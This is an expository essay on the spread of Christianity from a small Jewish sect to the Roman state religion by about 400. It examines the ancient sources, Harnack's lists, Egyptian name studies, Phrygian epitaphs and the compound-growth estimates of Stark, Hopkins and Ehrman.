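# How Christianity grew from a small sect to the religion of the Roman state

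## What was the Christian movement, and what did it become?

Christianity began around 30 CE as a movement among Jews in Judaea, a small territory at the eastern edge of the Roman empire. Its first members numbered perhaps a few hundred. By 400 the emperors had made it compulsory for all their subjects and banned the worship of the older gods. Historians use the term Christianization for the process by which the empire's people, institutions and public life became Christian. For most of that time, few Romans paid Christianity much attention. The historian Keith Hopkins (1998), in *Christian Number and Its Implications*, points out that Herodian, who wrote a political history of the years 180 to 238, never mentions Christians.

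| Date (CE) | Event |
|---|---|
| about 30 | The Romans crucify Jesus; his first followers gather in Jerusalem |
| about 50–60 | Paul, a Jew who had joined the movement, writes the earliest Christian letters that survive |
| 250 | The emperor Decius begins the first empire-wide persecution |
| 312 | Constantine wins control of Rome and takes the Christian side |
| 380 | Theodosius I and his co-emperors prescribe one form of Christianity for their subjects |
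| 391–392 | Theodosius and his co-emperors ban all sacrifice to the gods |

### Roman religion

Most people in the empire worshipped many gods, including the protectors of their own city, the spirits of house and neighbourhood, emperors living and dead, and great gods such as Jupiter. Christians later called these people pagans, from a Latin word for a country dweller. The pagans had no such name for themselves, because they did not think of their worship as one religion among several.

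Sacrifice was the central act. Worshippers offered an animal, wine or incense and expected the god's goodwill in return. The Latin tag *do ut des* ("I give that you might give") sums up this exchange. Performing the rite correctly mattered much more than private belief. Even a sceptic such as Cicero, who served as a priest reading the gods' will from signs, valued the rites as a source of social order.

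This made religion part of public duty. The men who governed a city also presided over its sacrifices, and the leading families filled the chief priesthoods. Surviving calendars of the city of Rome list about forty festivals a year. At home, the male head of the family led prayers at the household shrine, and his heir took over the family's rites along with the property. The Romans called good fortune with no obligations attached "an inheritance without rites". Under the emperors, people also made public vows for the ruler's safety. Anyone who stayed away from these rites looked disloyal and, people believed, might bring the gods' anger on the neighbours too.

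That framework left plenty of room for other gods. The Romans usually adopted the gods of the peoples they conquered, and cults of Isis from Egypt and Cybele from Asia Minor spread across the empire. In one inscription, a man from Bordeaux who had travelled to Italy to consult an oracle assures Onuava, his goddess at home, that he still makes his vows to her. He saw no conflict between the two, and people who joined the mystery cults, which offered secret rites and often hopes for the afterlife, likewise kept up their family and civic worship. The authorities did sometimes act against a cult. In 186 BCE the Roman Senate broke up groups of Bacchus worshippers because their oaths and secrecy made it suspect a conspiracy. But they normally tolerated cults that didn't interfere with the existing rites.

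### A Jewish sect with non-Jewish members

Jews were the large exception, because they worshipped one God and refused to sacrifice to any other. Roman rulers mostly tolerated this and granted them exemptions, largely because Jewish customs were ancient and ancestral, though relations broke down and major revolts began in 66 and 132.

The first Christians belonged to this Jewish world. They claimed that Jesus, a preacher from Galilee whom the Roman governor had executed, was the Messiah, the deliverer whom many Jews expected. They also claimed that God had raised him from the dead and that he would return to judge the world and give his followers eternal life. Hopkins suggests that around the year 40 they would have seen themselves as Jews who also believed in the divinity of Jesus. Scholars disagree about how early they thought of him as divine, but there is little doubt that they thought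 of themselves as Jews.

Paul and others changed the movement's position in Roman society by admitting non-Jews without requiring them to follow the full Jewish law. These recruits still had to accept the Jewish rule against worshipping other gods, which historians call exclusivity, but they had no Jewish ancestry to excuse them for it. A woman in Corinth could become a devotee of Isis and still worship at every other altar in town. If she became a Christian, she was supposed to give up the city's gods, its festivals and the shrine in her own house. Converts were therefore expected to make a visible break, and Hopkins thinks exclusivity distinguished Christians from most other religious groups of the time. He also suspects that pagans minded Christian behaviour more than Christian belief. Christians stayed away from public festivals and met in private. Tertullian, a Christian writer in Carthage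 around 200, expected them to make the sign of the cross repeatedly on their foreheads and to leave their doorposts bare when their neighbours hung wreaths.

Not everyone counted as a Christian lived up to this. In Hopkins's account, church leaders used the label "Christian" loosely and hopefully, applying it to occasional visitors, sympathisers who also attended synagogue, rich patrons whose help a group wanted, and people who went on sacrificing and saw nothing wrong in it. Christians also disagreed about what Christianity was. Epiphanius, a fourth-century bishop (the head of the Christians of one city), listed eighty heresies, meaning forms of Christian belief that his own side condemned. Augustine, a later bishop in North Africa, counted eighty-eight, and Filastrius of Brescia more than a hundred and fifty. Some of the people on those lists were sure that they were the true Christians,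 and their beliefs are known as heresies because their opponents won.

### The society in which it grew

Nobody knows the population of the Roman empire. Most historians use 50 to 60 million as a plausible middle figure. Hopkins notes that this convention goes back to Karl Julius Beloch, who in 1886 published an estimate of 54 million for AD 14. Other estimates run from 45 million to 120 million. The figure of 60 million is good enough only for judging orders of magnitude.

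About 80 per cent of the empire's people farmed. Perhaps 15 per cent, or as many as a fifth on some estimates, lived in its roughly 2,000 towns. Most of these towns were small, but Rome, Alexandria, Antioch and Carthage each had more than 100,000 inhabitants. Christianity was mainly a religion of the towns for its first three centuries, so the great majority of people lived where they were unlikely to encounter it.

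Wealth was extremely unequal. Hopkins reckons that a middling senator's income at the end of the first century could have supported 2,000 families at subsistence level. The senatorial aristocracy consisted of a few hundred families. Below them were the town councillors, rich landowners who ran local government, and then craftsmen, traders, labourers, slaves and the mass of peasants. Christians came mostly from the middle and lower ranks of the towns. ACOUP's *New Acquisitions*, an essay on the social make-up of the early church, cites epitaphs from the Christian catacombs of Rome that commemorate silk weavers, mirror makers, barbers and grooms. These people had enough money to pay for an inscription and probably stood near the top of their congregations. Poorer members left almost no trace. Some Christians were well-to-do, including Perpetua, a young woman of good family who was martyred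 in the arena at Carthage in 203 for refusing to give up her faith.

Letters and news travelled only as fast as a ship, a horse or a person on foot, and fewer ships sailed in winter. Few people could read. Hopkins follows William Harris's cautious estimate that 10 to 20 per cent of men, and far fewer women, had some literacy, most of it slow and basic. The rate was higher in towns and in the Greek-speaking east. Educated people wrote in Greek or Latin, but many people spoke Egyptian, Aramaic, Punic or another local language at home. Most people who learned of Christianity must have heard about it in person, from someone they could talk to.

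That conversation often happened in a household. A Roman household included slaves as well as kin, and its male head had wide legal power over both. He also led its worship, so a wife or slave who became a Christian alone was refusing a duty that he supervised. Until at least the end of the second century, Christians usually met in private homes, partly because they lacked money and partly because they feared attack. The earliest securely dated church building, at Dura-Europos on the Euphrates, is a mud-brick house from about 230. Its owners or congregation refitted it for worship some ten years before the town was destroyed in 256. The assembly hall held sixty-five to seventy-five people.

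### The surviving evidence

Christians wrote most of what survives about early Christianity, and they wrote it to encourage, instruct or defend other Christians. Paul's letters are valuable because they are the earliest of these texts and he took part in the events, but he had no interest in counting believers. When he tells the Christians of Rome that the whole world is hearing of their faith, he is complimenting them. The Acts of the Apostles, a narrative of the first decades written late in the first century, is harder to use. In it, James, the brother of Jesus, tells Paul that "tens of thousands" of Jews have come to believe, but Hopkins calls the book "notoriously unreliable".

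The oldest surviving pagan account of Christians is a letter of about 112 from Pliny, governor of a province in northern Asia Minor, to the emperor Trajan. Pliny had been executing Christians and asked whether his procedure was correct. He writes that the "superstition" had spread through towns, villages and countryside, and that the temples, recently deserted, were filling again thanks to his measures. Many historians have taken this as impartial evidence of Christian success, but Hopkins distrusts it because neglected rites were a literary cliché, Pliny edited his letters for publication, and it flattered him to describe a grave problem he had already begun to solve. Hopkins suspects that Pliny's Christians numbered in the dozens, but admits that this is a matter of judgement. A reader could reasonably think the group was larger and still doubt that it had emptied the temples.

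Tertullian was biased toward the Christians. In a plea for them to be left in peace, he told a Roman governor that they were "almost a majority in every city". The Christian accounts of martyrs' trials need similar care, since they differ considerably from the real court records that survive from Roman Egypt. Eusebius, bishop of Caesarea in Palestine, wrote the first full history of the church in the early fourth century and copied into it many documents that would otherwise have been lost. But he admired Constantine, and in the 330s he claimed that Constantine had forbidden sacrifice altogether. Marie Roux, in *Codex Theodosianus XVI.10.12 (8th November 392 CE)*, a commentary on a later law, agrees with scholars who argue that Constantine banned only sacrifices for telling the future, and only those held at night or in private, much as earlier emperors had done. The point is still in dispute,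 but on Roux's reading Eusebius credited Constantine with a policy that came some decades later.

Papyri and inscriptions, even epitaphs meant for posterity, were not written to make a case about the church. The dry soil of Egypt has preserved scraps of gospels, private letters and dozens of the certificates that people obtained in 250 to show that they had sacrificed. Nearly all the papyri, however, come from that one province. Inscriptions come from everywhere, but very few openly Christian ones date from the third century or earlier.

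The larger problem is that so much writing has been lost. Hopkins illustrates this with a deliberately low estimate. If fifty Christian communities each wrote or received two letters a year between 50 and 150, there would have been 10,000 letters, of which barely fifty survive. The losses were also uneven. For a thousand years, the people who decided which books to copy were largely Christian clergy and monks, and they had little reason to copy pagan attacks on their religion or the works of Christians whom the church had condemned. The pagan philosopher Celsus's book against Christianity is known only because Origen, a Christian, quoted it at length to refute it. Even the laws survive mostly through the Theodosian Code, a collection of imperial laws since Constantine that a Christian emperor issued in 438. Its compilers chose the extracts and probably shortened them.

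### What "state religion" meant by 400

A state religion is one that the ruler's law prescribes and funds while restricting others. The old Roman cults partly fit this description, because magistrates performed their rites and public money paid for them. But citizens who took part were free to worship any other god. When emperors supported Christianity by law, they also adopted its ban on worshipping other gods, which was new in Roman state religion.

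Christianity became the official religion of the Roman state gradually, and only after Constantine's reign. According to Roux, Christian emperors before the 380s did not set out to make it official, and as late as 371 Valentinian I still permitted the traditional public cult. In February 380, Theodosius and his two colleagues issued an edict to the people of Constantinople, which *"Edict of Thessalonica," also known as Cunctos Populos* prints in Latin and English. It declared that all their subjects should hold the faith of the bishops of Rome and Alexandria, in which Father, Son and Holy Spirit are one God, equal in majesty. The emperors judged everyone else "demented and insane". The edict dealt mainly with other Christians, so even a devout Christian could now break the law by rejecting this doctrine. According to History Today's *The Edict of Thessalonica*, Valens, who had ruled the east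 until 378, was an Arian, a member of the Christian party that denied this equality.

The funding had begun earlier, partly in the form of exemptions. UMass Lowell's *The Codex Theodosianus*, a set of translated extracts, includes a law of 313 that protected clergy from compulsory service as tax receivers and one of 321 that let anyone leave property to the church. Constantine also ruled that only Catholics could have such privileges and that heretics should pay fines. Restrictions on non-Catholics grew heavier under Theodosius. In 381 he and his colleagues gave the churches of rival Christian parties to bishops who accepted the official creed. They also barred Christians who returned to pagan worship from making wills. The bans on sacrifice followed in 391 and 392.

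None of this required most people to be Christians, and the laws are poor evidence that they were. The usual estimates put Christians at roughly 5 to 10 per cent of the population around 300. ACOUP dates the tipping point in the cities to around the middle of the fourth century, and in the countryside to far later. If that is right, the empire, where most people farmed, could have had a Christian government, cities and legal code while a large part of its people, possibly most, still honoured the old gods in some fashion. The proportion of Christians in 400 is a guess because nobody took a census.

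Enforcement also lagged. According to a note in *Imperial Laws and Letters Involving Religion AD, 364-395*, later laws show that officials unevenly applied a January 381 ban on heretical meetings. Theodosius devoted a paragraph of the 392 law to penalties for officials who failed to prosecute, which Roux thinks was probably because many of them still believed in the gods. People may have continued sacrificing at Gaza and at Mamre in Palestine into the early fifth century, and the law did not bar non-Christians from public office until 415.

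## How many Christians were there, and how is that known?

Nobody in the Roman empire counted its Christians. Every modern figure is an estimate, and scholars disagree about whether the evidence can support one. Most who give a figure put Christians at about 10 per cent of the population, or 6 million people, in the year 300.

### Who counts as a Christian

Hopkins calls "Christian" a "persuasive" category because church leaders used the label so loosely. In a hypothetical town, thirty people worship only the Christian God, thirty more come to the meetings but also sacrifice at the temples, and a rich widow lends her house for the meetings without giving up her other gods. The bishop could report sixty-one Christians. A governor who ordered the whole town to burn incense would find thirty who objected, or fewer if some lost their nerve. The definition alone can therefore change the total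 by a factor of two.

Hopkins raises the problem but, for the sake of argument, treats the category "Christian" as "broadly unproblematic". Other scholars think the problem can't be set aside. Éric Rebillard, a historian of early Christianity, argued in a 2012 book on North Africa that people were Christians intermittently, acting as Christians in some situations and not in others. David Frankfurter, a historian of religion, takes up the idea in a chapter of Brand and Scheerlinck (2023), *Religious Identifications in Late Antique Papyri*. One of his examples is a request to an oracle from sixth-century Egypt, addressed to the "God of the Christians", as if the person asking thought of him as a god other people worshipped.

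### What ancient writers claimed

Hopkins calls most ancient remarks about Christian numbers "sentimental opinions or metaphors", and the famous ones support his view. In the Revised Standard Version, an English Bible, the "tens of thousands" of Jewish believers in Acts become "thousands". Pliny based his letter on some trials, one anonymous list of names and the torture of two slave women, who told him about prayer meetings and simple shared meals. Pagan temples elsewhere did well for another two centuries, so even if Pliny was accurate, he was describing a local exception that can't be used to estimate Christian numbers across the empire.

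Tertullian boasted in another work that Christians had filled the cities, the town councils, the palace and the senate, and had left the pagans only their temples. About fifty years later the much-travelled Origen thought Christians were very few compared with the whole population. In *The Mission and Expansion of Christianity in the First Three Centuries*, the German church historian Harnack (1908) preferred Origen's account. This seems right, since Origen was defending Christianity and had little motive to understate its numbers.

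Early in the fourth century Lucian, a Christian of Antioch, said that Christians were by then "almost a majority in the world". Harnack treats this as an upper limit, because Lucian was judging from one of the most Christian regions and had every reason to boast, yet did not claim even half.

### Harnack's lists

Harnack's book is still the fullest collection of this evidence. He listed every town or district where an ancient source attests Christians before the reign of Trajan (98–117), then those attested before 180, then those before 325, and left out any place first attested later. That gives about fifty communities in the year 100 and about a hundred in 180. He knew that these were minimums, because the sources survive by chance and many churches must have left no trace. The lists also don't show how many Christians lived in each place, and some communities may have been small. Cyprian,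 bishop of Carthage in the 250s, thought it likely that the church in one African town could not afford to support one drama teacher who had to give up his work.

In North Africa, for example, Harnack estimated growth from the number of towns with bishops. Eighty-seven bishops voted at a synod there in 256 or 257, and the minutes give their towns. In *Expansion of Christianity*, an earlier English version of the same book, Harnack allowed for absentees and put the total at no more than 150. Optatus, a later African bishop, mentions seventeen towns that had bishops at the time of the persecution of 303, and only eight of these appear in Cyprian. Harnack inferred that the number of bishops had nearly doubled, to about 250.

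The inference is weaker than it looks. Almost a hundred African bishoprics are on record for Cyprian's time, about two-thirds of Harnack's 150, so if all seventeen towns had already had bishops, about eleven should appear in the record. Eight is not far short of that in so small a sample. The 270 bishops whom the Donatists assembled in 330 gave him better support. The Donatists were an African church that rejected clergy accused of giving way under persecution, and their bishops were only one side of a divided Christianity.

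For the empire as a whole, Harnack thought a single percentage "no manner of use", because the provinces differed so much. He sorted them into four classes as they stood around 300:

- In Asia Minor, Cyprus, Armenia and the city of Edessa, Christians were about half the population or dominated public life.
- They were a strong minority around Antioch, in Egypt, in Rome and southern Italy, in the North African provinces around Carthage and, less certainly, in Spain.
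- They were thinner on the ground in Palestine, Phoenicia, inland Greece and most of the Balkans.
- They were negligible in central and northern Gaul, in Germany and in the Alpine province of Rhaetia.

He estimated the number of Christians in most of that last group. Trier, its most important city, had one church with at most 500 to 1,000 members. At most twelve bishops, with 500 to 700 Christians each, plus some soldiers and natives, make a total of no more than 10,000 people.

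Earlier scholars had been more willing to guess. The eighteenth-century historian Edward Gibbon guessed that Christians were a twentieth of the population under Decius. For Constantine's time, Jacob Burckhardt and La Bastie guessed a twelfth, and Chastel reached the same figure by averaging a tenth in the east and a fifteenth in the west. Matter thought a fifth and Stäudlin a half, which Harnack rejected outright. But Hopkins reports that Harnack gave his own estimate in a footnote, declaring that Christians had probably grown from 7 to 10 per cent of the empire's people between 250 and 312.

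The 10 per cent figure has remained in use, but the 7 per cent figure deserves more attention. In a population of 60 million, it means about 4.2 million Christians in 250. Hopkins's constant-growth curve gives only 1.1 million for that date, though it reaches the same 6 million by 300. Harnack's footnote also fits badly with his own text, which dates the church's "first considerable expansion" to the seventy or eighty years after about 245. If 7 per cent were Christians by 250, most of the expansion had already happened.

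### The staff of the church at Rome

The closest thing to hard data is a letter that Cornelius, bishop of Rome, wrote in 251 and Eusebius copied into his history. Cornelius states that his church supported forty-six priests, more than a hundred lesser clergy and employees, and 1,500 widows and beggars. Harnack guessed that the church must have had at least 30,000 members to support them all.

Cornelius had a motive to exaggerate, because a rival, Novatian, was claiming his office. But forty-six is an unlikely number to invent, and many people in Rome could have contradicted him. It is harder to estimate the size of the whole congregation from the number of people it paid.

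Hopkins thinks forty households could perhaps support one full-time priest, especially with a wealthy patron. If the priest lived as they did, each household gave a fortieth of its income. At that rate, forty-six priests needed 1,840 households, or some 6,400 people at three and a half to a family, the ratio in Hopkins's model congregation. Supporting a hundred lesser clergy in the same way brings the total to about 20,000 people. The poor cost more than the clergy. If each of the 1,500 widows and beggars needed what one member of a family needed, together they needed as much as about 430 more families, which raises the required membership to about 80,000. But if members gave a tenth of their income instead of a fortieth, 20,000 people could have paid for everything.

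So 30,000 is a reasonable guess within a wide range, but it isn't a minimum. The possibility of rich donors widens the range further. The church's total support would have cost about as much as keeping 575 families, and Hopkins estimated that a middling senator had enough income to keep 2,000. Cornelius's church need not have had a senator, but a few wealthy members would have reduced the number of ordinary members it needed. It is also uncertain whether everyone who received food was a member, or whether the church met all their needs.

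The same kind of argument gives only rough estimates for Carthage. Uhlhorn, a nineteenth-century scholar, took a remark of Cyprian's to mean that Cyprian knew every member of his church, and concluded that it had at most three or four thousand. Harnack thought that too low, because thousands of Christians there had given in to persecution under Decius, but he agreed that the church did not have tens of thousands of members.

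Small differences in starting assumptions lead to very different estimates for the year 300. Harnack thought the Roman church had doubled, perhaps quadrupled, by the early fourth century. From a base of 30,000, that gives 60,000 to 120,000 Christians. According to Muehlenberg's *A Review of The Triumph of Christianity by Rodney Stark* (2011), the American sociologist Stark later estimated 300,000, or 66 per cent of the city. Harnack had warned against overestimating how Christian Rome was at that date, and Stark appears to have done so.

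### Names in Egyptian papyri

Egypt is the one province where historians can attempt something closer to a survey. Its papyri include many contracts, receipts and tax lists that name ordinary people, often with a date. In *Religious Conversion and Onomastic Change*, Bagnall (1982) reasoned that parents who became Christians would name their children differently, so names could be used to track conversion.

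The first step is to sort the people in dated documents by name. Biblical names and the names of martyrs or Christian emperors count as Christian. A name such as Sarapammon, which honours the gods Sarapis and Ammon, does not. Because many Christians had neutral or even pagan names, counting Christian names alone gives too low a figure, which has to be multiplied by a correction factor. Bagnall estimated this factor from documents of the sixth to eighth centuries, when nearly everyone in Egypt was Christian, by checking what proportion of people had recognisably Christian names. With a factor of 1.5, twenty such names in a list of a hundred people give an estimate of thirty Christians.

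| Year of document | Bagnall's 1982 estimate of Christians (per cent) |
|---|---|
| 274 | 2.4 |
| 275 | 13.5 |
| 278 | 10.5 |
| 310 | 18 |
| 313 | 18 |
| 318 | 50 |
| 353 | 78 |

He had the share rising to 90 per cent by the end of the century. The general direction is clear, but the individual steps can't be right. For example, they imply that the Christian share of Egypt's population grew fivefold between 274 and 275. Constantine's taking the Christian side in 312 probably doesn't explain the leap from 18 to 50 per cent, because most adults in a document of 318 had received their names before 300. Some Christians changed their names as adults, but hardly enough to produce a jump like that. The jumps more likely arise because the documents list different sorts of people from different places.

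Ewa Wipszycka, a historian of Christian Egypt, objected in 1986 that Bagnall was too ready to count two groups of names as Christian. Names built on the Egyptian word for god, such as Shenoute, could honour any god. Saints' names are ambiguous because many early martyrs had ordinary pagan names, which other families kept using for their own reasons. She also doubted that proportions from the sixth to eighth centuries held for the third and fourth. Bagnall replied in *Conversion and Onomastics* (1987) and revised his estimate of the pace of growth because scholars had redated one of his documents, which shows how little data the estimate rests on.

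Depauw and Clarysse (2013), in *How Christian was Fourth Century Egypt*, repeated the exercise with every personal name in the fourth-century documents. The database they used holds over 375,000 references to names from some 50,000 papyri and inscribed potsherds, according to Broux (2015). They also tested how reliably a Christian name identifies a Christian and re-estimated the multiplier. They estimated that Christians made up 20 to 30 per cent of Egyptians around 313 and a majority around 350. This growth is close to Bagnall's revised curve and slower than his original one. Frankfurter gives their figure for 400 as about 70 per cent.

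Walter Shandruk made a small independent check by applying Bagnall's criteria to seventy amulets, curses and love charms that name the people they were made for. Dosoo's *Magical Names* reports the result as 64 per cent Christian by the fourth to fifth century and 83 per cent by the fifth to sixth. This supports the slower curve, although Dosoo dates Depauw and Clarysse's Christian majority to the mid-fifth century, a hundred years later than they do. Shandruk also found that the early Christians in his sample used both Christian and non-Christian magic.

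Frankfurter (2014) made a similar objection to the whole method in *Onomastic Statistics and the Christianization of Egypt*. He asked what makes someone count as Christian and what a new name signifies. Parents might name a boy Menas, after a saint, because his mother had a dream at the saint's shrine, because a holy man told them to, because they hoped for protection or because the name was in fashion. As an adult, he might attend church but also sleep in an old temple to receive a dream and light lamps for Isis every year. Depauw and Clarysse replied that Christianity was "digital rather than analogue", meaning that a person was either Christian or pagan.

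That reply is too simple to describe the people in Shandruk's charms. But Frankfurter accepts the general outline of the curve and disputes what it means. The names are good evidence that Christian stories and saints had become part of family life in Egypt within about a century, but much weaker evidence of how many Egyptians had stopped honouring other gods. They also cover only one province, and there is little evidence from before the middle of the third century.

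### Tombstones in Phrygia

Epitaphs can show a family's religion if the family chose to display it, but most have no date, which makes it hard to track how the Christian share of a region's epitaphs changed over time. For this reason, Harnack found the Christian inscriptions of Africa almost useless for the period before Constantine. He was not sure that one of the few with an early date, from 238, was Christian.

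Phrygia, an inland region of western Asia Minor, is the best place to try because so many tombstones survive there. It also has a reputation as an early Christian stronghold. The archaeologist William Ramsay, whom Harnack quotes, wrote that Christianity spread there with "marvelous rapidity" in the second century along the road to Ephesus, but grew strong only in the fourth century in the parts bordering north Galatia. Stephen Mitchell, Robert Parker and Peter Thonemann have since examined the evidence village by village and found that religious practices overlapped heavily.

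Rebillard (2026) builds on and extends their work in the main case study of *The triumph of Christianity redescribed*. According to the *Bryn Mawr Classical Review* (2026), he concludes that many of the stones cannot be assigned to one religion. Families asked a god to guard the grave without naming the god, and Christ appears in the region alongside many other gods. The stones also do not show one religion steadily replacing another. The reviewer expects debate over whether Rebillard goes too far, but thinks he does not.

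This ambiguity makes epitaphs almost useless for counting Christians. Suppose that out of a hundred epitaphs, ten are plainly Christian, twenty are plainly pagan and seventy could be either. The Christian share is then anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent, depending on what the historian assumes about the seventy. Rebillard's reading is less secure as a claim about the people themselves, because an ambiguous stone doesn't prove that the person buried under it had mixed loyalties. A strict Christian might have used the local formula out of habit, or out of caution in a century when open allegiance could be dangerous.

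### Is any total worth having?

The first chapter of Rebillard's book, "The impasse of Christians' numbers", traces the estimates from Gibbon to Stark and beyond. According to the reviewer's summary, Rebillard concludes that each set of figures depends on "a presumed outcome", meaning that scholars know Christianity won and arrange the numbers to lead to that result.

The charge fits the best-known figures well. Stark began with 1,000 Christians in the year 40, a number that Hopkins calls arbitrary, and ended with the conventional 6 million in 300. The figures of 7,400 for the year 100 and 210,000 for the year 200 come from assuming a constant growth rate between those two points, so they are not evidence about either date. Harnack's high numbers likewise suited his belief that Constantine merely recognised "what was inevitable" and that Christianity had won Asia Minor before the emperor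 appeared. The charge applies less to the name studies, whose data come from the documents, although their multiplier still depends on what Egypt looked like later, when it was fully Christian.

Hopkins in effect replies that he never offered the figures as facts. He compares his line to goalposts, "arbitrarily placed, but good to measure the game against". If his total for 200 were too low by a factor of five, Christians would still have been under 2 per cent of the empire. It would have to be too low by a factor of about twenty for Tertullian to be right about every city. Even if all of Hopkins's Christians had lived in the towns of the east, or in Rome and Carthage, they would have been about one in thirty of the people there.

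The strongest evidence for small numbers before 200 is Herodian's silence about Christians, the scarcity of Christian inscriptions and the lack of any church building before the third century. None of this depends on Hopkins's line. Christians who kept out of sight could account for part of it, but millions could hardly have stayed hidden. Anyone who explains the growth by mass conversions in the first two centuries therefore has to explain why so few people noticed. The evidence limits the estimates much less for the middle of the third century, when there could have been 4.2 million Christians, as Harnack estimated, or 1.1 million, as on Hopkins's line. The lower figure would require much faster growth afterwards.

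The historian Robert Louis Wilken, quoted in The Gospel Coalition's *Early Church Growth*, also estimates 10 per cent, or about 6 million Christians, for the year 300, but cautions that no hard demographic data exist. The table below compares the other estimates. Percentages refer to the whole empire unless the entry names a province, and a dash means the works cited here give no figure.

| Author | About 100 | About 200 | About 300 |
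|---|---|---|---|
| Gibbon | – | – | 5 per cent (about 250) |
| La Bastie; Burckhardt; Chastel | – | – | about 8 per cent |
| Matter | – | – | 20 per cent |
| Stäudlin | – | – | 50 per cent |
| Harnack | no total; about 50 known communities | no total; about 100 known communities (180) | 7 per cent (250), rising to 10 per cent (312) |
| Stark, rounded by Hopkins | 7,400 (0.01 per cent) | 210,000 (0.35 per cent) | 6 million (10 per cent) |
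| Depauw and Clarysse | – | – | 20 to 30 per cent of Egypt (about 313) |
| Rebillard | rejects totals | rejects totals | rejects totals |

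## Can steady compound growth account for the numbers?

The arithmetic connecting 1,000 Christians in the year 40 to 6 million in 300 comes from Stark's *The Rise of Christianity* (1996). Both figures are guesses, but Hopkins and several later writers have built on his calculations. According to the historian Bart Ehrman, specialists received the book badly, partly because Stark used ancient sources uncritically. Ehrman still thinks the calculations are by far the book's most significant part.

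### Stark's curve

Stark needed a starting number and an ending number. In his opening chapter, *Conversion and Christian Growth*, he rejects the figures in Acts, which has 120 believers a few months after the crucifixion and 5,000 soon afterwards. Jerusalem probably had no more than 20,000 inhabitants, or only 10,000 by one estimate. As a modern example of inflated numbers, he cites a Toronto magazine's claim in 1984 that the city had 10,000 Hare Krishna members, when researchers who checked found 80. He settles on 1,000 Christians in the year 40 as a cautious figure and uses the conventional estimate of 6 million for the year 300.

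The formula for constant growth between two such dates is the one for compound interest:

N(t) = N₀ × (1 + g)^((t − 40) / 10)

If there were 1,000 Christians in the year 40 and their number grew by 40 per cent every decade, there would be 1,400 in the year 50, 1,960 in 60, about 7,500 in 100, 218,000 in 200 and 6.3 million in 300. Hopkins's slightly lower totals of 7,400 in 100 and 210,000 in 200 correspond to a rate of 39.7 per cent, which gives 6 million in 300.

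Growth of 40 per cent a decade is about 3.4 per cent a year (the tenth root of 1.4 is about 1.034). At that rate, the number of Christians doubles about every 21 years (ln 2 / ln 1.034). This is net growth, so new members also had to replace everyone who died or left. A congregation of seventy, about as many as the hall at Dura-Europos held, would have had to grow by two or three people a year.

Steady growth also explains the apparent surge in Christian numbers before Constantine. Origen thought Christians were few in the middle of the third century, yet some sixty years later Constantine saw an advantage in embracing their church. Stark notes that many scholars inferred that something extraordinary happened in between. On his curve, the total rises from 1.2 million in 250 to 6.3 million in 300 at the same 40 per cent per decade as before. Growth of this kind looks negligible for two centuries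 and then dramatic, without any change in how people join.

### How much depends on the endpoints

Stark obtained 40 per cent by solving for the rate that joins his two totals:

g = (N₃₀₀ / N₄₀)^(1/26) − 1

The twenty-sixth root flattens even large differences between the totals, as the table shows for four pairs of endpoints.

| Christians in 40 | Christians in 300 | Growth per decade | Implied total in 100 | Implied total in 200 |
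|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 million | 40 per cent | 7,400 | 210,000 |
| 10,000 | 6 million | 28 per cent | 44,000 | 510,000 |
| 1,000 | 3 million | 36 per cent | 6,300 | 138,000 |
| 1,000 | 30 million | 49 per cent | 10,800 | 570,000 |

Assuming ten times as many Christians at the start lowers the required growth rate by less than a third but multiplies the total for the year 100 by six. Agreeing on the rate therefore does little to help historians estimate how many Christians there were in 100.

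It also follows that a believable rate can't confirm the endpoint. The last row uses Stäudlin's guess of half the empire, which requires growth of 49 per cent per decade. Anyone who accepts 40 per cent as realistic would have trouble calling 49 impossible. An estimate of 3 million or 6 million would pass the same test just as easily. Stark found that an unremarkable rate can connect 1,000 Christians to 6 million, but only evidence from outside the curve can show whether either number is right.

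### The Mormon comparison

Stark thought the rate realistic because the Mormon church, founded in the United States in 1830, had grown by about 43 per cent per decade. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* dates the comparison to 1880 to 1980 and adds that counting from 1830 makes the Mormon rate higher and the match a little less close. Ehrman, in *the rate of christian growth*, also gives 43 per cent as the rate the early Christians needed, but that must be a slip, since it would produce nearly 11 million Christians by 300.

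The comparison does show, from membership records, that a religious movement can keep up such a pace for a century. But it's a single case, and Stark chose it from among the successes. Most new religions stay small or disappear, and a sample that included them would make 40 per cent look exceptional. In another post Ehrman remarks that Stark was an expert on the Mormons, so it is no surprise that this comparison appealed to him.

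Unlike the early Christians, the Mormons recruited in fast-growing populations, so part of their increase came with no gain in their share of the population. Astral Codex Ten notes that the Roman population stayed steady or rose slowly for hundreds of years, which means that nearly all of the Christians' growth had to be a gain in share. Mormon missionaries in America also spoke mostly to people who already believed in one God and the Bible. Ehrman makes the same point about Charles Finney, a nineteenth-century American revival preacher, when a reader compares his mass conversions to those in Acts.

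The Christians also had to sustain the pace for 260 years, and fast growth in one century is a poor guide to growth in the next. Ehrman told a reader that if the Mormons kept growing as they had since the 1830s, they would make up half the US population in about a century, which few people would expect.

### Ehrman's falling rate

Ehrman objects to Stark's starting number. In the gospels, the first believers in the resurrection are the eleven remaining disciples and a group of women, so he starts with about twenty people in the year 30. Reaching 6 million by 312 would then require growth of 56 per cent per decade. Starting with forty people would require just under 53 per cent.

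However, a constant growth rate of 56 per cent per decade seems to give too few Christians in the early years. There would have been only about 460 in the year 100, or about nine in each of Harnack's fifty known communities. Ehrman thinks that Paul persecuted the movement before joining it about three years after Jesus' death, so there must already have been enough Christians to count as a nuisance, but at this rate there would have been only twenty-three.

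So the growth must have started fast and slowed. In *The Triumph of Christianity* (2018), which shares its title with a book of Stark's, Ehrman assumes growth of 300 per cent per decade for the first forty years. The total then quadruples every ten years, from 20 to 80 in the year 40, 320 in 50, 1,280 in 60 and 5,120 in 70. Ehrman describes the forty years as ending with Paul's last surviving letter, but that letter is usually dated nearer 60, and the choice matters for the decades that follow. Patheos' *How Did Christianity Grow from 20 people to 30 million* gives Ehrman's later totals, from which the rates can be worked out:

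| Period | Ehrman's total at the end | Implied growth per decade |
|---|---|---|
| 70–100 | 7,000–10,000 | 11–25 per cent |
| 60–100, if the fast phase ended in 60 | 7,000–10,000 | 53–67 per cent |
| 100–200 | 160,000 | 32–37 per cent |
| 200–300 | 2.5–3.5 million | 32–36 per cent |
| 300–400 | 30 million | 24–28 per cent |

Ehrman estimates far fewer Christians than Stark in the year 40, about the same number in 100, and roughly half as many in 300. His estimates fit the gospels and Paul's letters better, but he simply chose growth of 300 per cent per decade as a "sensible rate". They still leave few Christians for Paul to persecute, since quadrupling every decade gives only about thirty in the year 33. Either a good many people joined in the first months, or Paul was persecuting a very small group.

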